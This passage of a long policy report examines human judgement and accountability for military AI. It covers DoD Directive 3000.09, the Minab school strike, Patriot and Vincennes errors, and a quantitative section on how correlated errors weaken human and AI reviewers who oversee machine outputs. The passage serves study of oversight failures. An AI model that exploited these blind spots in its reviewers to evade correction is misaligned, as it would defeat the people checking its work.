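The 97 per cent figure is for the tool's plans before anyone reviewed them. A battle manager who received 100 of them would need to find three bad ones, and the published results do not show how many of the bad plans people caught. People might do well, because spotting a flaw in a finished plan can be easier than writing a sound one, but they might also reject good plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust in the system. That is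 a healthy attitude to a rough draft, but it will become harder to maintain as the tools improve and the drafts need fewer corrections.

The 2026 trials have not filled the gap. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another DASH but gives no figures for speed or workable plans. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* dates that DASH to July. Captain Adam Sochia said that in the May trial his team went from one tasking every 50 to 60 minutes to five or six in the same time. That leaves the team roughly ten minutes per tasking to read the options, choose one and notice anything wrong with it.

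## Rules on human judgement, and who answers for an error

A battle manager with ten minutes to approve an AI tool's plan counts as being in the loop, even if ten minutes is too short to judge the plan. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, instead requires that people using a partly or fully autonomous weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use. The directive does not define an appropriate level, and it does not cover most of the software that armed forces now use for routine work.

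### What counts as human judgement

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes the 2023 version in his annotated edition as the first major update since then. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update and a co-author of the West Point study, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He also said it prohibits no particular weapon.

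The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. If a commander sends a drone to destroy three tanks she has seen in a photograph, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself and chooses when to strike. If she sends it to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley, it is autonomous, because under the directive a tank model is too general to count as a selected target.

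Nobody approves each attack in the valley, so no human is in the loop. The commander may still have exercised judgement by establishing that the valley held no civilians or friendly tanks, limiting the search to half an hour and choosing a drone that recognised this tank reliably in tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says the policy calls for human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not for manual control of it. A US government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ even between functions of the same weapon.

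Some flexibility is unavoidable, because a ship's gun and a drone over a town need different kinds of supervision. But Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that nobody had defined an appropriate level of human judgement or settled who decides it. That is a serious weakness, because officials are unlikely to break a rule whose meaning they can choose.

Other parts of the directive are more definite. The services must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The Patriot tactical director in 2003 needed this information before ordering the launchers to ready.

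A rule requiring a human in the loop would be easier to check, but a person could satisfy it by approving everything unread. Directive 3000.09 is more demanding in principle, because the services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this happens. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through its review.

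### Which systems need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before units receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

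Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. The exemption also covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and systems that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements on judgement and testing. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises the section of the 2026 defence act that deals with notifying Congress of such waivers.

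Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on how the military intends to use it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons are technically able to act autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because policy restricts their use. Commanders may not lift such a restriction without the required senior approvals, but no technical limit prevents them from doing so.

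Applied to the systems in the earlier cases, the text gives roughly these results:

| System | Does the directive cover it? | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil and the personnel agents | No, they are not weapons | None |
| Army Cyber Command's AI agents | No, cyberspace capabilities are outside it | None |
| Maintenance software such as ODIN | No, it is not a weapon | None |
| An unarmed supply robot in US service | No, unarmed vehicles are outside it | None |
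| Maven | Not clearly, since it proposes targets but fires nothing | None, unless it counts as part of an autonomous weapon |
| Phalanx gun on automatic | Yes, as a supervised autonomous weapon | Exempt, because it defends a crewed ship |
| Patriot on automatic against missiles | Yes, as a supervised autonomous weapon | Probably exempt when it defends a base with people on it |
| Drone that hunts any tank of one model | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Required twice |

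The directive does not clearly cover Maven. It mentions software that identifies, prioritises and cues targets, but only as a function of a weapon system, whereas Maven is a planning program that sends coordinates to many different weapons. At Minab, the missile hit a target that people had approved, so the strike was consistent with the directive's central idea of human control. But the directive also requires anyone who authorises or operates a covered weapon to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, and the planners may have failed to meet that requirement.

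CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain, the linked programs that take a target from detection to attack, as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring tools like Maven under the testing rules. The Pentagon would also have to decide where the weapon begins, because the chain includes databases of buildings, and the error at Minab was in one of these.

Software outside the directive is still covered by the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. These state that personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop and use, and that its data sources should be open to audit. But they do not require anyone to approve a chatbot's summary of a pay claim, nor do they set a standard for how carefully a person must read it.

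### The 2026 rewrite and the Senate's draft

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that a Pentagon memo on AI from January 2026 had apparently dropped the directive's requirement for human judgement. The directive stayed in force, however, and President Trump ordered a new version of it in a memorandum of 5 June, known as NSPM-11. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to write it and required a review every year after that. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum is meant to speed up the adoption of AI while preserving "clear lines of accountability" in the chain of command.

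A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Marine Corps veteran, asked the defence secretary in a letter how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. According to DefenseScoop, he was particularly worried that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or civilians, leading the host country to expel American forces.

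The deadline passed on 3 September. The administration had still published nothing by late September, according to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report by China's Xinhua news agency on a Washington Post investigation. No revised text appears to have become public by early December either, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. An unpublished revision could exist, because the law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of a change within 30 days but not to publish it.

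Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make human judgement a legal requirement. On 10 June it finished its draft of the annual defence bill, described in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies more of what it involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection, and the Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft would also write the senior review into law and bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

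The records may be the most useful part of the draft. The military has said it cannot tell which of its strikes used AI, and nobody can assign responsibility for a recommendation that was never recorded. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, while the president's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that must check the tests.

The text draws mainly on a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also includes much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that he aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

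A draft approved in committee becomes law only if both houses pass the same text and the president signs it. It is unclear how much of this draft has survived those later stages.

### The UN talks and Britain's policy

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In September, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats doubted they would agree on a text. The United States and Russia then had safeguards removed from the draft, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), which also relays Washington Post reporting.

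The Xinhua report adds that the deleted passages had required weapons to be predictable and reliable. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. This account depends on documents and three unnamed sources. If it is right, Washington opposed internationally some of the safeguards in its own directive. The clause on reviewing AI-selected targets would have gone further than the directive, because it could have applied to software like Maven as well as to weapons that fire by themselves.

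On 21 November the governments agreed to start drafting international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write them. The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement. The decision places no new duty on any commander yet.

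Britain uses different words for a similar idea. According to a comparison of allied policies on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, a British directive from November 2024, JSP 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight". An earlier Ministry of Defence policy refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through whatever human involvement suits the context. The standard in JSP 936 is no easier to measure than the American one, but it applies to AI across British defence, including decision-support and office software that the American directive leaves out.

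These differences matter when allies share software. The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to decide on a target that a partner country's model has proposed with a confidence score of 0.94. Even if that score is accurate, six of every hundred such proposals are wrong. The commander asks the legal officer whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies, and published Australian doctrine has no settled answer. The article suggests that the legal officer should first ask whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. That is a good question, although at Minab the independent evidence would probably have included the same wrong label.

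### Feasible precautions and good faith

All these policies rest on the law of war, which applies whatever tool an attacker uses. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States never joined the protocol, but two legal assessments of Minab, Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), treat this duty as customary law, binding on all states.

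What is feasible depends on the time and means available. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute and could not see the wider air picture. The planners of the Minab strike had a fixed target, a building that commercial satellites could photograph. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to compare an old image with a new one, checking 1,000 fixed targets takes about 333 hours, or one working week for eight or nine people. American planners may not have had that many trained analysts to spare, but a state that chooses when to attack can hardly use a shortage of time as a full excuse.

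Just Security therefore finds the use of years-old data hard to reconcile with the duty of precaution. Human Rights Watch goes further and calls the strike a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Both wrote before Central Command's inquiry ended and relied on press accounts of its early findings. Later reports of bypassed warnings and optional checks have strengthened their argument.

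Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake about a target can make an attack lawful. On one view, an attack on a school breaks the law whatever the attacker believed. In the American view, a commander who acts on a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is military has complied with the law. Both views often lead to the question of whether the belief was reasonable, because sincerity alone is not enough. Relying on a database is reasonable if its entries are usually current and somebody has checked the entry for the target. It is much less reasonable if the staff know that entries may be a decade old.

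Good faith matters more in criminal law. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge for the crime of attacking civilian objects. A planner, even a careless one, who sincerely thought the school was a naval building has not committed that crime. Human Rights Watch also counts reckless violations as war crimes. By that standard, the reported warnings could matter, because ignoring a known and serious risk is roughly what recklessness means. But a general warning that many files are old gives a commander much less notice than a specific warning about one building. The court would not normally have jurisdiction, because neither the United States nor Iran is a member.

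### Who could answer for Minab

The operators who launched the missiles probably bear the least blame. A crew far out at sea receives coordinates and has no practical way to check what is there. Soldiers must refuse an obviously unlawful order, but an order to hit what the file described as part of a naval base would not have looked unlawful to them. Just Security raises the separate question of whether anyone reassessed the target after the first missile hit. If the later missiles arrived within about a minute, as a teacher recalled, the crew had no time to do this, and the responsibility lies with whoever planned several missiles at once.

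Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for crimes by subordinates if the commander knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute applies this stricter "should have known" test to military commanders. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it, although Just Security describes this as the test for commanders. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, so if every subordinate made an honest mistake, there is no underlying war crime for the commander to answer for.

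That leaves commanders answerable for their own decisions. An officer who approved the strike, or who bypassed the warnings about old intelligence, could have neglected a duty without intending harm. Article 92 of the US military's criminal code covers such negligence. Just Security considers it the most realistic route to individual accountability, because a prosecutor would have to prove only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and culpably failed to perform it.

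Article 92 applies only to people in uniform, while many intelligence analysts and all the software engineers are civilians. The general time limit for a court-martial is five years, so a failure to correct the label in 2016 or 2019 would probably be too old to prosecute, unless the law treated it as continuing. The officers most exposed to prosecution are therefore those who handled the target in its last few months, even though the people who first let the label go out of date had far longer to fix it.

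The Defense Intelligence Agency owned the data, and an owner of bad data has had to answer for it before. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA, relying on outdated maps, had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply office. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Responsibility for the Minab strike is more widely spread. American doctrine requires Central Command's targeting staff to check a label they inherit, and military lawyers also review the target. But a lawyer who receives the agency's label as fact will approve the strike for the same reason the analyst did, and each office can then say that it reasonably relied on another.

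Developers are even harder to hold liable. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued both the US government and companies that had built the Aegis system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the case, holding that American law does not allow such claims over combat. The Pentagon has since sought more control over how it uses vendors' products. Arms Control Today reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Pentagon later took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A company that has no say in how its model is used has a good argument that the user should answer for the results, but it would still be responsible for a defect it knew about and concealed.

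The state remains responsible because international law attributes the acts of armed forces to their government. Human Rights Watch notes that a government that violates the laws of war must investigate and owes full reparation, including compensation. It owes this even if no court has found an individual guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed in the shoot-down of Flight 655, although it admitted no liability and had not disciplined any officer.

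As far as public reports show, nobody has yet been held to account for Minab. The US government has announced no prosecution, dismissal or reprimand, and no compensation for the families. The inquiry may recommend some of these, but it is unpublished, so the families cannot challenge its findings.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by sufficiently autonomous weapons. He rejected three candidates. Programmers cannot predict everything a learning machine will do, and they may have warned the army of this. The commander who deploys the weapon does not choose its targets. The machine does choose them, but punishing it makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because he held that fighting a just war requires someone to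 be responsible for each death.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that existing legal rules govern human decisions and so do not cover killing by machines that select their own targets. His example is a Ukrainian test two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said his side knew "everything will be dead" in the area it chose.

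That remark points to the main reply to Sparrow. Whoever chose the field knew what the drones would do there, and so can be held responsible for the choice, as an artillery officer is for a barrage. More generally, a commander who uses an unpredictable weapon knowingly risks other people's lives, and can be blamed for taking that risk even if nobody could foresee whom the weapon would kill. Just Security takes the same position on targeting software, arguing that legal responsibility for verification "cannot be delegated to an algorithm".

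The reply works well for reckless use and for the state's duty to pay. It is weaker when a commander has completed every test and followed every procedure, and the weapon still fails in a way nobody expected. Punishing that commander would be unfair, and if the state pays compensation, there is still nobody identified as at fault. Armed forces already face this gap in responsibility when a conventional missile malfunctions, so it is not unique to AI. The gap would grow if commanders used weapons whose errors were both common and hard to explain.

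Minab does not fit Sparrow's argument closely. A person wrote the label, people failed to correct it, and people approved the strike. Responsibility is hard to assign because many people each contributed a small part over ten years and the government has kept the record secret. If investigators found that Maven had given the old label more weight, the case would fit Sparrow's argument somewhat better, but people would still have chosen to trust Maven.

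### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite injustice. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she described accidents in which the nearest person took the blame for a system they barely controlled. She called this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but an indicator light led operators to think it had closed, and much of the early blame fell on them.

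An Army board wanted a Patriot tactical director reprimanded, although others had devised the standby rule, chosen the automatic mode and cut the training. The director had some control, so the case for blame had some basis. But punishing only the director would have left the next crew with the same rule and equipment.

Policies that require a responsible human can put more people in this position. A reviewer who must approve hundreds of AI-proposed targets in a shift can be punished for an error they had no fair chance to find. The Senate draft's phrase "ultimate human responsibility" carries this risk. The draft also requires records and a real ability to intervene, which reduces the risk, since investigators could see what the reviewer had been shown and how long they had to act.

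Blame can also shift from people to AI. A headline saying that AI caused the Minab strike would suit any official who ignored a warning or left a database uncorrected. An investigator can guard against both errors by asking what each person knew, what they could have changed and how much time they had. At Minab, the officers who set the pace of the campaign and decided which checks were optional had more power over the outcome than the last reviewer to see the file.

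## How errors change when people step back

In most of the cases so far, somebody had a chance to stop the error before it did harm. The table below lists who that was and why they did or did not stop it. The table omits paperwork and supply robots because nobody appears to have published an account that traces one of their errors from origin to effect.

| Task | Error | Source | Who could have caught it | Why they did or did not |
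|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 repair records | Safe jets marked as grounded | Missing or corrupt records of parts | Mechanics and squadron leaders | Often caught: they could inspect the aircraft |
| Flying an F-16, 2016 | Student blacked out and the jet dived | Force of a hard manoeuvre | Auto GCAS | Caught: it needed no approval and had a map of the ground |
| Air defence, Tornado, 2003 | Friendly jet shown as a missile | Broad criteria and a failed identification signal | Patriot crew | Missed: they had a minute and the same faulty evidence |
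| Air defence, F/A-18, 2003 | Launch that nobody intended | A false or misidentified track, with batteries on automatic | Tactical director | Missed: the director expected a further decision before launch |
| Air defence, Vincennes, 1988 | Climbing airliner reported as a descending fighter | Crew's misreadings | Officer with the correct height at his console | Missed: he trusted a colleague and had seconds to check |
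| Target checking, Belgrade, 1999 | Embassy bombed as a supply office | Poor method of locating the building; old address for the embassy | Reviewers, and officials who had visited the embassy | Missed: reviewers used the same databases and nobody asked the officials |
| Target checking, Minab, 2026 | School listed as military | Label years out of date | Analysts, reviewers and commanders | Missed: a correction never reached the database, and commanders bypassed warnings |

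In both successes, the check used evidence that did not come from the source of the error. Mechanics looked at the jet instead of its records, and Auto GCAS compared the flight path with the terrain regardless of what the pilot believed. The Patriot crew and the target reviewers worked mostly from information that was already wrong. On *Vincennes*, the right figure was available, but nobody looked at it in time.

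Most of these cases are well known because they ended badly, so they can show how errors get through but not how often they do. Two of the worst, *Vincennes* and Belgrade, involved mainly human mistakes. Automation changes the mix of errors, partly by repeating some existing ones on a larger scale.

### One fault in many places

A tired clerk who copies 1,000 coordinates may make five unrelated mistakes. Software doesn't make that kind of mistake, but if it misreads one map format, it gets every coordinate from those maps wrong in the same way. Any Patriot battery using the same criteria as the one that misidentified the Tornado could have made the same mistake about another jet descending towards its base. The identification fault on the *Gettysburg* also affected other ships.

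Buying AI models from several companies only partly protects against shared mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after accounting for the agreement that higher accuracy alone produces.

A repeated fault does have the advantage that a single repair can remove it everywhere. Narrower criteria would have protected every friendly jet at once, whereas telling a thousand clerks to be careful has little effect. But somebody has to notice that several errors share a cause, which is difficult when each unit sees only its own errors.

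### Faults that look right

People catch many mistakes because they look wrong, such as a target in the middle of the sea. Software either rarely makes such mistakes or filters them out, so the ones that reach a reviewer are more often plausible. In the Air Force trials, the plan to use infrared-guided weapons in cloud was well formed and would have passed a quick reading. A system's error rate can fall while its remaining errors become harder to find. A reviewer who caught nine in ten mistakes from last year's software may catch a much smaller share from this year's.

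An out-of-date entry is especially plausible because it was once true. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, a nurse explained why it is tempting to trust one. The dose had not changed for three shifts, so "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That reasoning is usually right, because most doses and most buildings don't change from one check to the next.

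The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that many people can miss outdated data even when no AI is involved. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), testimony by its director, George Tenet, an intelligence officer had the street address of a Yugoslav military supply office but needed its coordinates. He estimated them with a method meant for land navigation and chose a building about 300 metres from the right one. Three CIA meetings reviewed the target without questioning the method. Reviewers elsewhere then checked the coordinates against a database in which an analyst had already entered them, which Tenet called "a circular process". The reviewers also checked for nearby embassies, but every database still listed the Chinese embassy at its old site, four miles away.

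One officer nearly stopped the strike. The target had nothing to do with his usual job, but he had heard of it by chance and remembered that the supply office was a block away. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the attack, but left for training before he could pass on further evidence. When he raised the matter again, the aircraft was already on its way. If software lets a much smaller staff handle each target, fewer people will come across one by accident and remember something that isn't in the file.

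Albergotti points out that at Minab, too, reviewers who saw only the old information had little reason to doubt the target. Maven helped planners turn such labels into strikes far more quickly.

### Exceptions and late handovers

A clerk with a form that doesn't fit the procedure can phone someone. With software, the designer has to provide a route for such cases to reach a person with the authority to act. Neither ALIS nor the target database behind the Minab strike had a reliable one. Mechanics who knew that a jet was sound, and an analyst who knew that the school site had changed, could not count on getting the official record corrected.

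Software may also hand a problem back to a person too late. The Patriot's tactical director, for example, could only have aborted a missile already in flight. Even handovers between people can be confusing. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. *Machine Failing* reports that the captain had put the ship's navigation system into a backup mode that let crew at several stations take over the steering, and that the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller.

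Auto GCAS avoids this problem because it returns control only after the danger has passed, so the pilot does not have to handle an emergency on waking.

### The errors that become rarer

Software does not get tired, so it should reduce slips in copying, arithmetic and routine watching. Before Maven, analysts copied information between systems by hand, and each time they could mistype a coordinate. The sailors on *Vincennes* had to compare successive altitude readings themselves to tell whether the airliner was climbing, which a computer could have done for them.

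In some tasks, even an expert's intervention makes the result worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. In medicine, *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) cites research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent.

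Gains of this size can easily outweigh the new kinds of error. The reduction in errors caused by haste is the least secure gain, because commanders may use the time the software saves to handle more cases, leaving the person who checks the results to hurry.

### Twelve minutes or twenty hours

Suppose a headquarters must check 1,000 items a day, about the number of targets that Maven and Claude suggested on the first day of the Iran war, according to The Decoder. Its reviewers work ten-hour shifts, do nothing else and never look at the same item twice.

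- 20 reviewers have 200 hours between them, or 12 minutes per item.
- 2,000 reviewers have 20,000 hours between them, or 20 hours per item.

The staff sizes come from Probasco's comparison of a Maven team with a 2003 targeting cell. The real cell never had 20 hours to check each target, because its members also had to find targets and plan strikes. The calculation shows only how quickly checking time shrinks when a force cuts staff but has the same number of items to check.

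Twelve minutes is plenty of time to confirm a target's coordinates. If comparing old and new images took 20 minutes per target, 34 reviewers could cover all 1,000 targets, so a headquarters could restore a serious check without going back to 2,000 people. But if it raised the pace to 5,000 targets a day, which Manson says Maven can process, 20 reviewers would have less than two and a half minutes per target.

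Reviewers could also spend five minutes on each of 900 items and 75 minutes on each of the other 100. That would work well if someone could tell which 100 needed the extra time, but the most dangerous exceptions look like routine items.

### Why a second check protects less than it seems

More time is of limited use to a reviewer who has only the machine's information. Suppose the software is wrong about 2 per cent of items, and a reviewer would miss an error in 10 per cent of items chosen at random. If their failures are independent, meaning the reviewer does no worse on the items the software got wrong than on any others, both fail on 0.2 per cent of items (10 per cent of 2 per cent).

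That is seldom true, because some items are hard for everybody. A correlation measures how strongly two failures tend to fall on the same items, and it is zero when they are independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the standard formula to auditors of AI systems:

P(both fail) = m × r + ρ × √[m(1 − m) × r(1 − r)]

Here *m* is the machine's error rate, *r* is the reviewer's and *ρ* is the correlation. With *m* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.10, the first term is 0.002 and the square root is 0.042. A correlation of 0.2 adds 0.0084, for a total of 0.0104. About ten items in 1,000 now get through with an error, instead of two. The check removes nearly half of the machine's mistakes, but a commander who assumed independence would expect it to remove nine-tenths.

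Shared information alone can produce this correlation, even if nobody is lazy or tired. Suppose that 10 of the software's 20 errors come from out-of-date records and that the reviewer sees only those same records. The reviewer will miss all 10, however careful they are. If the other 10 are ordinary slips, the reviewer will miss about one of them, for a total of about 11, which is close to the formula's result.

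Giving the reviewer different evidence, such as a current photograph or a telephone call to somebody who knows the place, reduces the correlation. This can matter more than the reviewer's accuracy. A worse reviewer who misses 20 per cent but fails independently lets through 0.4 per cent of items, less than half as many as the better reviewer with the shared records. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) similarly argues that software for marking suspicious features on breast X-rays could be very useful if it was especially good at the cancers people find hardest, even if it was much worse at most others.

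The order of work matters too. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, notes that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. The same problem arises in hospitals when one nurse double-checks another's work. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, cites observations that only about 1 per cent of double-checks were fully independent, even where nurses carried out over 90 per cent of the required checks. In most of them the first nurse's information influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

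The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured it for military reviewers, but it is not extreme. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models judged whether images offered as legal evidence were real, and the correlation between people and any one model was 0.26 to 0.34. Error rates in that task may be very different from those on a target list, though, and error rates limit how high a correlation can be. If the machine is wrong 2 per cent of the time and the reviewer 10 per cent, the maximum is about 0.43, at which point the reviewer catches none of the machine's mistakes.

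The four AI models agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.66 to 0.84. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which the votes of nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes. Central Command's new AI checks should therefore help most when they bring in outside information, and least when they only have another model read the same old entry.

Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by comparing how often a reviewer misses the machine's own errors with how often the reviewer misses independently planted ones. In the example, the reviewer misses 10 per cent of planted errors but 52 per cent of the machine's. At those rates, a headquarters that tested its reviewers only with randomly planted errors would underestimate how often they miss the machine's errors by a factor of about five.

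### Bad operators or bad software

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that many accidents blamed on operators began years earlier, when officials and contractors bought and designed the software. American forces have mostly used the "waterfall" method, in which developers write the requirements, then design, build and finally test the system. Operators first try it near the end, when changing its basic design costs too much. Ding argues that this leaves operators with confusing controls and with hazards that went unnoticed or were found too late to fix.

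Ding's best evidence is that warnings came before the accidents. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, pushed for a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of the system. *Vincennes* sailed without such a display. Tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, because a timing error grew the longer its computer ran. Engineers had already written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. It is hard to blame operators for these design failures. Ding also counted over 70 references to Captain Rogers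 in the official *Vincennes* report and none to the contractor.

The argument is weaker as a full explanation. The *McCain*'s crew were acutely tired and had too little training on the steering system. Ding replies that the captain used the backup mode partly because he could not understand the automated functions. Better rest and training could still have helped. On *Vincennes*, the petty officer could see the correct height. Ding accepts that the false track in the F/A-18 case better fits the rival theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems inevitably fail in ways nobody foresaw. The standby rule in that case also came from commanders, not a contractor.

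Ding studied three accidents and one success. He gives no count of waterfall systems that never had an accident, so his cases cannot show how much the waterfall method raises the risk. The success was planning software for the 2021 airlift from Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an outage within 12 hours, during an operation of 2,627 flights. Ding admits that this was a single mission and that a failure there would have had milder consequences than a failure in a weapon.

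What happened at Minab, after his article came out, only partly supports his argument. The disconnected tools and the late replacement for a 1980s database were acquisition failures. But commanders also bypassed the prompts when the software flagged old intelligence for re-verification. A better design process might have made those prompts more specific, but it could not have made commanders slow down.

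The F-35 is also a mixed case. Lord and Patt write in *Compiling Advantage* that its core software is still mostly locked into waterfall development, so each new version can take years. Their point applies more to the aircraft than to ALIS, its logistics system, where much of the trouble came from parts that arrived without their records.

Auto GCAS fits the part of Ding's argument about listening to operators, because pilots influenced the system both in testing and in service. But its development took nearly three decades, so rapid releases were not essential to its success. The cases as a whole support Ding's claim that inquiries should go back to the design and purchase of the software. They also support examining how people used it, because an inquiry into Minab that looked only at procurement would miss the officers who bypassed the warnings.

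## The arguments for and against a human in the loop on repetitive missions

Before a repetitive mission starts, a commander has to decide whether a person must approve each step. Officials and scholars who oppose requiring approval mostly cite the danger, fatigue and speed of war. Those who support it worry about situations nobody planned for.

### Danger, fatigue and numbers

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described a scenario to Pirate Wires in which hundreds of drones attack a military base at night while the troops sleep. No human could stop them all, he said, but an AI system with a laser might. Anthropic, which was then negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on its models, agreed to an exception for this case.

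The scenario is a good argument for automatic defence of a base, which Directive 3000.09 already exempts from senior review, but it has little bearing on other work. Ukraine's supply robots show that an army can often take people out of danger and still have them steer the robots from a distance.

The argument for automation extends beyond fatigue to other human limits. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who "perceives the world accurately" and feels no fear or anger. Real soldiers are biased, emotional and physically limited, so he expects that machines will eventually obey the law of war better than people do. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that people will still take part in such a war and will probably become less humane by working with these weapons. The *Vincennes* crew's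 mistakes support Heller's description of people under stress. His forecast about machines is harder to assess, because machines that succeed in tests may not succeed in battle against an enemy trying to deceive them.

There is also too much information for people to read. In Defence IQ's *Are militaries too afraid to automate?*, Mike Baciewicz, who runs an automation company, points out that armed forces' data can grow exponentially but their staff cannot. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Lofgren of NATO proposed to "let machines do the processes and let humans make the decisions." That works for copying coordinates but less well for ranking targets because, as Annett and Giordano argue, software that ranks and filters the options has already made part of the decision.

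### Ninety seconds

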